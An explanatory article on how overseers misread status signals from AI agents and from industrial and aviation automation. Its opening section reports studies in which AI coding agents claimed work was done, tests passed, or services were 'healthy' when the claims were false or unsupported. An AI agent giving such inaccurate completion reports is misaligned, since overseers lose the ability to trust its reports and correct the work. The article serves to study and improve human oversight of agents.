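# How Overseers Misread the Status Signals of AI Agents

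## What is a status signal, and what counts as misreading it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a large language model turns a person's goal into a plan, and software connected to files and services carries it out. The overseer is the person responsible for accepting, stopping or correcting the work. Overseers seldom watch the work itself and instead act on status signals, which are short indications of an agent's state or result, such as a label, a green check mark, a closing message or sometimes silence. A status signal can mislead an overseer because it is false, or because the overseer takes a true signal to mean more than it does.

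Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix how a billing program handles dates, goes to a meeting, and comes back to this report: "Done. All tests pass. Risk: low. No issues found." Each of the four statements needs its own evidence.

| Statement | What it would have to rest on | What a hurried overseer takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | A comparison of the request with the program as it now stands, in the place where the developer wanted the change | The job is over and the ticket can close |
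| "All tests pass" | A recorded run of a known set of tests on the final version of the code, with no failures and no skipped tests | The code works |
| "Risk: low" | A scale that names the harm in question, and an assessment of these particular changes against it | Approval is safe |
| "No issues found" | A search of known scope, by a method able to find issues of the relevant kind | There are no issues |

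In real reports, the last two columns can differ widely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examines conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then conceded. In one, the agent had merged some changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to a shared repository before reporting "Done." But the pull request (the proposal to add the change to the project) tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the code, which the agent had not pushed to. The tests and the push were real, but the developer still didn't have what they had asked for.

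It is also easy to infer too much from a passed test. In another of these conversations, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. But the test had used a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung when the user tried it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work and found that many relied on test results instead of reading the code. Several of the developers knew that this shortcut is only as good as the tests.

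A null output is an empty result, a zero count, a message such as "No issues found", or the absence of an alert. The same output can follow a thorough search, a search of only three files, or a search that crashed before it began. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code-checking tool, kept only the summary line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and then reported "All clean." The line showed that a check had run, but not that it had found nothing, and a later run turned up a formatting error.

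"Risk: low" is the hardest of the four to interpret. The label might describe how likely an error is, how much damage it would do or how hard that damage would be to undo, and the agent might have assigned the label itself.

All four statements lack status semantics, the rule that fixes what must be true for a given signal to appear. A traffic light has such a rule, but an agent's closing message usually doesn't, because the language model composes it afresh each time. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how agents report their own progress, concludes that such messages are useful as diagnostic evidence but unsafe as the sole authority wherever the surrounding software could work out the same state from events it has recorded itself.

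### From the state of the work to the overseer's decision

A status signal is one link in the chain between the actual state of the work and the overseer's action. A process checks part of that state, a display shows something about the check, and the overseer infers something from the display and acts. In the billing example, the program might mishandle 29 February. The tests work correctly but try only ordinary dates, so the screen accurately shows "All tests pass". The developer concludes that date handling works and releases the faulty program to customers.

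The chain can break at the display, where the signal itself is false. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection pushed a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health result named an older version, and later checks found the old process still running and the new one not yet started. The developer needed other evidence to discover the error, however carefully they read the agent's report. False claims are common enough to matter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 52.8% of the runs that left a review incomplete ended with an explicit claim that it was complete.

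A failure can also occur earlier, between the work and the check. The signal is then true but has low coverage, meaning that the check examined only a small share of the relevant material. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory test agents on data about fruit flies. The task was to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. One agent returned figures within the permitted tolerance, so the benchmark marked the answer correct. When the researchers reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly as a proxy for all of them, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group mean. The pass mark was accurate about the figures, but the benchmark had not checked the method, which is most of what makes the figures useful to a scientist.

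The failure can also lie with the reader, who takes a true signal to mean more than it does. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) reports 21 false completion reports from one set of trials. In five of them, the agent saw that a data-transfer job had been submitted successfully and took this as proof that the data had arrived, though the target still held zero bytes. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made much the same inference in 1979 from a light that showed only that a valve had been commanded to close. In the transfer cases, the reader was itself an agent, so its over-reading became a false signal to the next reader. The "All clean" report came about in the same way.

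Narrow coverage and over-reading are easy to confuse, because a signal that covers little does no harm until someone assumes it covers more. A workable way to separate them is to ask whether the reader could see the signal's limits. "225 provider tests pass" shows what was tested, so an overseer who concludes that the change has reached the right branch has over-read it. "All tests pass" doesn't show which tests exist, so even an attentive overseer couldn't tell from it that no test covered a leap day. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because a designer who knows that people read "healthy" as "the new version is healthy" is partly at fault when they do.

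Yang and colleagues make a related distinction about agents' reports. They separate claims that the agent's records contradict from claims that go further than the records can support, and they note that a claim isn't necessarily false because it lacks support. They count both kinds as unfaithful and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of 435 reports, so that figure isn't a rate of outright falsehood.

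### Modes and automation bias

A signal's meaning can also depend on the agent's mode, the state that determines how it behaves and treats the user's input. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a "planning mode", in which they worked out an approach with the agent, and an "agentic mode", in which the agent acted. After planning, "done" would mean that a plan exists, while after agentic work it would mean that files have changed. An overseer who has lost track of the mode can misread even a clearly worded message.

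Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated cue instead of seeking other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the standard account to research on pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue. When Mosier's group simulated an engine fire, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not burning after an automated checklist advised it, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. In an error of omission, the kind that null outputs can lead to, a person fails to act because no cue came. For example, a pilot might let the aircraft drift from its altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter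 showed the drift.

Jovchevski and colleagues say a person shows automation bias only if contradicting evidence was within reach. They call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence and strong when the person sees it but follows the machine anyway. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By this definition, a developer who accepts a false "All tests pass" when nothing on or near the screen contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Calling every such error automation bias would blame the overseer's habits when the display is often at fault.

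### Why oversight depends on signals

An overseer could in principle avoid all this by following every step, but even a small task produces a long record. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words.

The longest runs have also grown longer. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it hands control back to the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the median in the same study was around 45 seconds and that nearly every percentile below the 99th changed little.

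Running several agents at once is also a minority habit, though not a rare one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's agent Codex and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once in the week examined. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. Most of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, where use is unrestricted, and they present staff use as an indication of what heavy use may later look like elsewhere.

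For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in a research organisation who regularly ran agents in parallel, most often three at a time. The developers switched between windows, waited for spinners to stop, and occasionally found that an agent had been idle, waiting for someone to answer its question. A stopped spinner looks much the same whether the agent has finished or is stuck. The researchers then built a dashboard that marks a finished session "completed" in green, then prompts the developer to inspect the result before confirming it as done. This separates the agent's report that it has finished from the overseer's acceptance of the result.

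Many overseers don't watch the agent during the run. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents live, and the oversight work they discussed most was reviewing runs afterward. The researchers suspect this is partly because the tasks were small, and a run that ends quickly gives little reason to watch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one large company and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. With longer tasks, overseers would have a different reason not to watch, but they would probably still come back at the end to a summary.

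### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, an approach that *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) had already applied to inaccurate and unfair outputs. In signal detection theory, the "signal" is the thing to be found, here a fault in the agent's work. A status signal such as "Done" is only a cue, a piece of evidence about whether a fault is present.

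When an overseer must accept or reject each run, rejecting a faulty run is a hit and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a sound run is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. Signal detection theory treats the overseer's ability to tell faulty runs from sound ones separately from their readiness to reject runs. The usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the overseer rejects faulty and sound runs at the same rate.

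Suppose that 30 runs in 100 contain a fault, and that "Done" appears after 95% of sound runs and 80% of faulty ones. An overseer who accepts every "Done" and rejects the rest catches 20% of the faulty runs (the hit rate) and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.8. Among the runs marked "Done", 26.5% are still faulty, only slightly below the 30% among all runs. If the overseer is told to be more suspicious but has only the message to go on, they can only reject some of the "Done" runs at random. Rejecting half of them raises the hit rate to 60% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 52.5%, so the overseer is stricter but no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones.

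Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring, and the breaks in the chain fit them fairly well. First, the relevant cues must be available. A false "healthy" supplies a bad cue, and a bare "All tests pass" omits what the overseer needs to know, which is what the tests covered. Second, the overseer must be able to detect the cues, and the developers who missed a waiting agent did not. Third, the overseer must interpret the cues correctly, and over-reading is a failure to do so. Intervention has its own preconditions, including the authority to act and a workable way of doing so. If an overseer understands the situation but cannot stop the agent, the problem is serious but is not misreading.

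## How did control-room instruments mislead operators at Three Mile Island and Texas City?

In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was stuck open for more than two hours while the operators believed it was shut. They had evidence that the valve was open but attributed the evidence to other causes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) took more than 150 formal depositions, so the record shows what the operators thought as well as what they did.

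### The valve and the light

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor. The steam generators draw heat from the coolant that runs through the reactor core. Without feedwater, the coolant grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let off steam and water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Up to this point the plant was responding normally. But the core still gave off some heat, which the coolant had to carry away.

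At Three Mile Island, the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had dropped. The electric power that had opened it was cut, which was the command to close, but the valve stayed open. The President's Commission found that a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. Some of it left through a line that the operators were using to drain what they thought was excess water.

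The leak ended at 6:22 a.m., when the operators shut the block valve, a backup on the same line. It is unclear who thought of closing it. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the block valve in a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

The plant had added the light only about a year earlier, after the relief valve stuck open in a previous incident. Its designers chose the right valve to monitor, but they wired the light to show the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

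### Evidence against the light

Several instruments pointed to an open valve, or to the loss of coolant that it was causing.

| Time | Cue | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | High temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve | An old leak, and heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| From the first minute | Rising water level in the pressuriser while coolant pressure fell | Too much water in the system |
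| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Water of unknown origin; they later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | Unusually high neutron count in the core | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam |
| After 4:20 | Rising temperature and pressure in the reactor building | A need for cooling, so they turned on fans |
| Shortly after 5:00 | Violent vibration of the main coolant pumps | A danger to the pumps and pipes, so they shut the pumps off |

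The drain pipe's temperature gave the most direct evidence of whether the relief valve had closed. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another told operators to shut the block valve at 130°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had shut the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of around 200°F. He also reasoned that the relief valve had just released hot steam and the pipe would take time to cool, so he expected it to be hot whether or not the valve had closed. A later reading would have been more informative, because leftover heat would have faded while an open valve would have kept the pipe hot. Zewe recalled temperatures of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F.

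The pressuriser level gauge was even more misleading. The pressuriser is a tank connected to the coolant system that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators normally used its level to judge how much water the whole system contained, and they had been trained not to let the system fill completely because pressure then becomes hard to control. About five and a half minutes into the accident, coolant began to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushed water out of the core and into the pressuriser, raising its level. The gauge measured the tank's level correctly, but the operators inferred from it that the reactor was full. They had already cut emergency water injection from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

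The control room made it harder for operators to reconsider. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission also found that some key indicators were on the back of the panel, several instruments had gone off-scale, and the printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour late and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so the crew could learn little from a lit alarm about whether anything had changed.

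The episode resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, but the term doesn't fit perfectly, because the crew faced a flood of alarms and Zewe had a reason for discounting the hot pipe.

### Commanded state and actual state

The light showed the valve's commanded state, but the operators needed to know whether the valve had actually closed. The commanded and actual states match whenever the machinery works, so people can rely on a command light for years without noticing the difference. After a close command, the light looks the same whether or not the valve has moved, so in the signal-detection terms of the previous section, it has a d′ of zero for stuck valves.

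Three backup pumps in the emergency feedwater system started automatically, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Someone discovered the problem eight minutes into the accident, and an operator opened the valves. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

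An indicator can therefore show the actual state of a pump without showing whether water is flowing where it should. Similarly, in the data-transfer trials described earlier, the accepted request showed only that the transfer had been commanded. Even after data arrives, the program that needs it may not be able to read it. An overseer has to know whether "done" means that the request was accepted, that the data arrived, or that the program can read it.

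### How much the light explains

The light helps explain why the leak lasted so long, since the operators could have ended it by shutting the block valve. It doesn't explain why they cut the emergency water supply, although retellings often make the light the cause of the accident. The President's Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. After the operators shut the block valve, they waited almost another hour before restoring high-pressure injection, although the top of the core was already uncovered.

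An earlier incident also counts against a simple explanation of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressuriser level rose while pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection of cooling water. There were no serious consequences, because they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been at only 9% power. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clear instructions and warned that the same error could do great damage under other conditions. No new instructions reached the Three Mile Island operators in that time.

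Other investigations had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' inappropriate actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but considered this explanation incomplete. It blamed training that had not prepared operators for such an accident, confusing procedures, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the design of the control room. For example, the panel displayed pressure and temperature separately, and nothing on it showed directly that together they meant the coolant was boiling. Given these deficiencies, the commissioners thought an accident of this kind was eventually inevitable. Correcting the light would probably have shortened this accident, but operators at similar plants would still have had the same mistaken rule about the pressuriser.

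### What regulators required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with an action plan. Item II.D.3 called for every licensed plant, and every applicant for an operating licence, to show the position of the coolant system's relief and safety valves in the control room, according to the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Operators would then see the position of the valves instead of the command sent to them. The NRC later clarified the item in NUREG-0737.

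That fixes the fault in the 1979 light, but an operator still has to notice the new indication and act on it. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned (Generic Letter 80-61)*, sent to plant owners in 1980, calls the indicator a "diagnostic aid" and notes that it takes no automatic action. The lights for the closed feedwater valves were accurate, but the crew overlooked them for eight minutes. Position sensors, wiring and displays can also fail, sometimes long before anyone notices, so it is still good practice to compare a position light with pressures, flows and temperatures.

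Knowing that a valve is stuck is of little use without a way to isolate it, so regulators also required that block valves be able to close and stop such a leak, according to the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*. A separate item addressed the most important question in 1979, whether the core was getting enough cooling. The NRC asked for an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" of inadequate cooling that would give advance warning, could not be set off by an unrelated condition, and covered the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. Plants could combine instruments to achieve this, for instance by checking a water-level gauge against temperature sensors at the top of the core.

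### Texas City and the level reading

The requirement to cover the full range addresses a different problem from the position light's. A gauge can measure the right quantity and still mislead operators when that quantity goes outside the gauge's range. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how operators restarting a distillation tower pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without removing any. The control board operator had kept the outlet valve closed, apparently because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

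The Texas City tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall. Its level transmitter measured a range of about five feet, all within the bottom nine feet, and displayed the level as a percentage of that range. By late morning the liquid was far above that range, according to investigators' later reconstruction, but the display still showed an ordinary percentage.

| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
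| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The reading fell because the transmitter measured the liquid's level by the buoyant force on a solid body hanging in it. That force equals the weight of the displaced liquid, so it depends on both the submerged volume and the liquid's density. Within the measuring range, a rising level submerges more of the body and raises the reading. Once the liquid covers the whole body, only a change in density can move the reading.

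The CSB tested the transmitter and calculated that, when fully submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity of 0.705 (0.705 times as dense as water). Because the buoyant force is proportional to density, a submerged transmitter's reading is roughly the liquid's specific gravity divided by 0.705. When the tower overflowed, the liquid at the bottom was at about 300°F and had a specific gravity of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 78%. The screen showed that same figure at 1:04 p.m. The submerged transmitter's reading fell as the liquid warmed, even though the heat also expanded the liquid and helped raise its true level.

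Poor calibration was part of the problem. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower had processed a different fluid. Correct calibration for the hot liquid would have kept the reading near 100% instead of letting it drift down, and a gauge stuck at full scale might have aroused suspicion. It still couldn't have distinguished nine feet of liquid from 158. Some industrial systems mark invalid measurements with a code, but here the operator saw only a believable percentage. An agent's status field that always reads "success" would be similarly misleading, because it would look normal whatever had happened.

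The operator had reasons to believe the display. He expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, and it appeared to do so. He also thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, but a submerged transmitter could not show whether the level had risen above that range. A second high-level alarm, independent of the transmitter, was broken, and he took its silence as confirmation. Workers outside could not check the level by eye because residue had made the tower's sight glass unreadable for years.

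One alarm did work, coming on at 3:09 a.m. during the night shift's initial filling and staying on until the explosion. But crews routinely overfilled the tower during startups, because too low a level could damage the furnace. In the last 19 startups, including this one, the tower had run for more than 50 hours with that alarm active. Like the 52 lit alarms at Three Mile Island, it had become a normal sight in the control room.

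Operators could have caught the error without a level gauge by comparing the flows into and out of the tower. At 10:10 a.m. about 20,000 barrels a day were entering, and the display showed 4,100 leaving through the outlet valve. The outflow figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving, but even from those numbers operators could have suspected that liquid was building up. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. British regulators had recommended such a calculation after a similar failure contributed to explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994.

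The board operator grew concerned about the lack of outflow and began to open the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m. Hot liquid started to leave at 12:59, and a heat exchanger passed its heat to the incoming liquid. The contents expanded further and spilled over the top at 1:14. Relief valves sent the overflow to a drum and stack that could not contain it. A vapour cloud formed, and an idling truck probably ignited it.

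Some of the misleading signals dated from before the startup. When operators tried to move a pressure-control valve from the control board, colleagues outside saw that it had not moved. A supervisor who knew of the fault signed a statement that all control valves had been tested and worked. Instrument technicians had checked only some of the alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time for more, and he then initialled the checks as complete. Technicians tested another alarm, on the drum that later overflowed, every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod and confirming that the switch responded. The float was full of liquid and had a hole that had probably been there before the accident. The test could not reveal this because technicians lifted the float with the rod instead of letting liquid raise it.

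The CSB blamed the disaster on how BP ran the refinery, rather than on the transmitter or the person reading it. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and was also running two other process units. The only supervisor with experience of the unit had left for a family emergency, and BP had cut training and staff. The refinery had also placed trailers full of workers as close as 121 feet from the drum. BP's managers were reassured by the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries, which they relied on as a measure of safety even though it was a poor guide to the danger of a major explosion.

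## How do people lose track of which mode a machine is in?

On many machines, the meaning of a control or display changes with the mode. The misleading instruments at Three Mile Island and Texas City did not have this problem. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the everyday example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a tape gets a phone call and presses "mute", but the sound stays on because the remote is still sending commands to the video recorder, and only the television responds to "mute". Nothing on the remote shows its current setting, so the user has to remember which button they pressed last.

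A mode error occurs when a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Early research on mode errors dealt with fairly simple devices, such as word processors, which changed mode only on the user's command, so users could in principle avoid every mode error by remembering what they had pressed. Remembering was no longer enough once designers built machines that change mode by themselves.

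### Automation that changes its own mode

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, the software that can fly an airliner along a route and height profile that the pilots enter. Its mode can change because a pilot selects a new one, because the aircraft reaches a target such as an altitude, or because the software changes it to prevent something unsafe. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system abandons the requested climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. A pilot who has made no error, or has not acted at all, may therefore still be mistaken about what the aircraft will do next.

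In a 1995 journal paper, Sarter and Woods developed their argument that the old idea of mode error was too narrow for such systems. A supervisor needs mode awareness, which they define as the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour. A confused pilot can do harm by leaving the controls alone, because the automation carries on without them, whereas a confused user of a word processor does no harm until they press a key. Mode confusion can therefore lead to errors of omission as well as errors of commission, the terms used earlier for automation bias.

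A pilot's own input can also change the mode unexpectedly. On one type of airliner, pilots normally entered a mode called OPEN DESCENT by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower one was enough. In this mode the engines went to idle and the autopilot held the chosen speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits the pilots had programmed. Sarter and Woods think this is how a crew at Bangalore entered the mode without realising it, shortly before a fatal crash. The crew discovered that the aircraft was in OPEN DESCENT only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

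Asaf Degani had a similar experience in his car. He set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a wet night, and when the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60. Ten miles later he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting the car to slow down for a bend. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control came back on and drove the car into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

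Andre and Degani drew a diagram of the cruise control's states and the events that move it from one to another, which is a simple relative of the formal methods that can search a design for mode confusion. They found that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls what the car was about to do. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was on with no speed in force or engaged but temporarily overridden by the driver's foot. The car would keep slowing down in the first state but hold 40 in the second. The analysis assumes that the driver doesn't remember what they did earlier, which is fair after ten miles of motorway, though it would be a harsh assumption about someone using a word processor.

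*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a paper on driving automation, describes two kinds of knowledge that researchers include in mode awareness. The first is knowing which modes a vehicle has and what each does, and the second is knowing which mode is active now. Degani knew plenty about the modes but lost track of which one was active because nothing in the car reminded him.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

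Sarter and Woods surveyed airline pilots about problems with the flight management system and watched other pilots train for computerised cockpits. They then built the most common problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots each flew it in about an hour on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had used a computerised cockpit in regular service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

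Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about what the automation would do in less common situations.

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle at once; 16 left this step out |
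| Which two important mode indications will appear during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude |
| How do you leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on? | 3 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |

The take-off question is the most worrying. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back without disconnecting it, they move forward again when the aircraft needs to stop. At 64 knots the system changes mode, and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Four pilots gave the right answer, but one of them did so because he thought his answer was standard procedure, and didn't know the reason for it.

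Pilots might not abort a take-off the way they say they would when asked. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

During the final descent in the simulator, the observer cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the related symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but the delays suggest that a disappearing symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault.

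Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. They were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods suggest that they were treating the system like a colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to go there. The display correctly showed the target the pilot had entered, but the aircraft was not acting on it.

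Experience helped with some of this, but it didn't make pilots good judges of their own knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said afterwards. The gaps were larger than earlier surveys of pilots had suggested, partly because pilots could fly most flights with a few familiar modes and so never met the situations they misunderstood.

These results don't show how often pilots lose track of modes in normal flying, because the participants were volunteers and the researchers had designed the flight to expose gaps. Most of the questions in the table also test whether pilots knew how the system works, rather than whether they knew which mode it was in. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a pilot who doesn't know that the mode changes at 64 knots won't look for the indication that it has changed. Sarter's later review of some 20 years of research, *Investigating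 Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, still lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes of mode errors.

### Two digits at Strasbourg

Sarter and Woods noticed another problem with one modern cockpit. Pilots could specify a descent as a rate, in feet per minute, or as an angle below the horizontal, and they entered both through the same small display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same there as one of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot had to check a separate indication to know which one the autopilot would follow.

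On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The aircraft had begun its descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an analysis by the German research group RVS, gives its height two miles further on as 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet and descending at 800 feet a minute, but it was descending at 3,300 feet a minute.

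According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the case, the pilots' recorded conversation indicates that they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the autopilot's angle mode, the display would have read −3.3. In vertical speed mode, −33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. If the crew entered those digits in vertical speed mode, they would have commanded the descent that killed them, and the display would have shown that command accurately.

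Accounts of mode confusion often state as fact that the crew selected the wrong mode, but the investigators were less certain. The FAA summary says this was "not conclusively established". The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) left open several explanations for the steep descent, including an unintended command by a crew who had misjudged the autopilot's mode and a fault in the control unit. Its findings, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, say that the design of the mode controls could have contributed to the accident.

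The authorities addressed the hazard without waiting to settle the cause. Within a month, the French aviation authority had warned airlines that crews might confuse the two modes and asked them to check their procedures and training. The Commission of Investigation later recommended that the A320's control unit show the target unambiguously, in ordinary units, and that the target also appear on the main flight display. Pilots looked at that display to see the result of their commands, but its symbols made this mistake hard to spot.

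### The Therac-25

Mode problems also occur in medicine. Sarter and Woods mention studies of physicians using computerised devices in operating theatres, including automatic controllers for intravenous drugs during heart surgery. These studies found similar overconfidence and a similar link to poor feedback. The best-documented medical case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

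The machine had an electron mode for shallow tumours and an X-ray mode for deeper ones. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the machine made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, the patient received far too much radiation.

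On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready, so she turned the beam on. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54".

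A sheet attached to the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no document that explained it further. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The message was therefore true, but it covered two situations that called for opposite responses. The dose display appeared to settle which one had occurred, because it showed that the patient had received six of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested.

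The machine had also gone into a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A more serious problem triggered a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset. After a pause, the operator only had to press "P" to proceed. She did, and the beam fired again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock the first time and was getting up from the table when the second burst came. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died of complications five months later.

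The reading was probably low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. A US Food and Drug Administration memorandum noted that the program gave no warning when the radiation exceeded what the detectors could measure. The Texas City level transmitter had the same defect.

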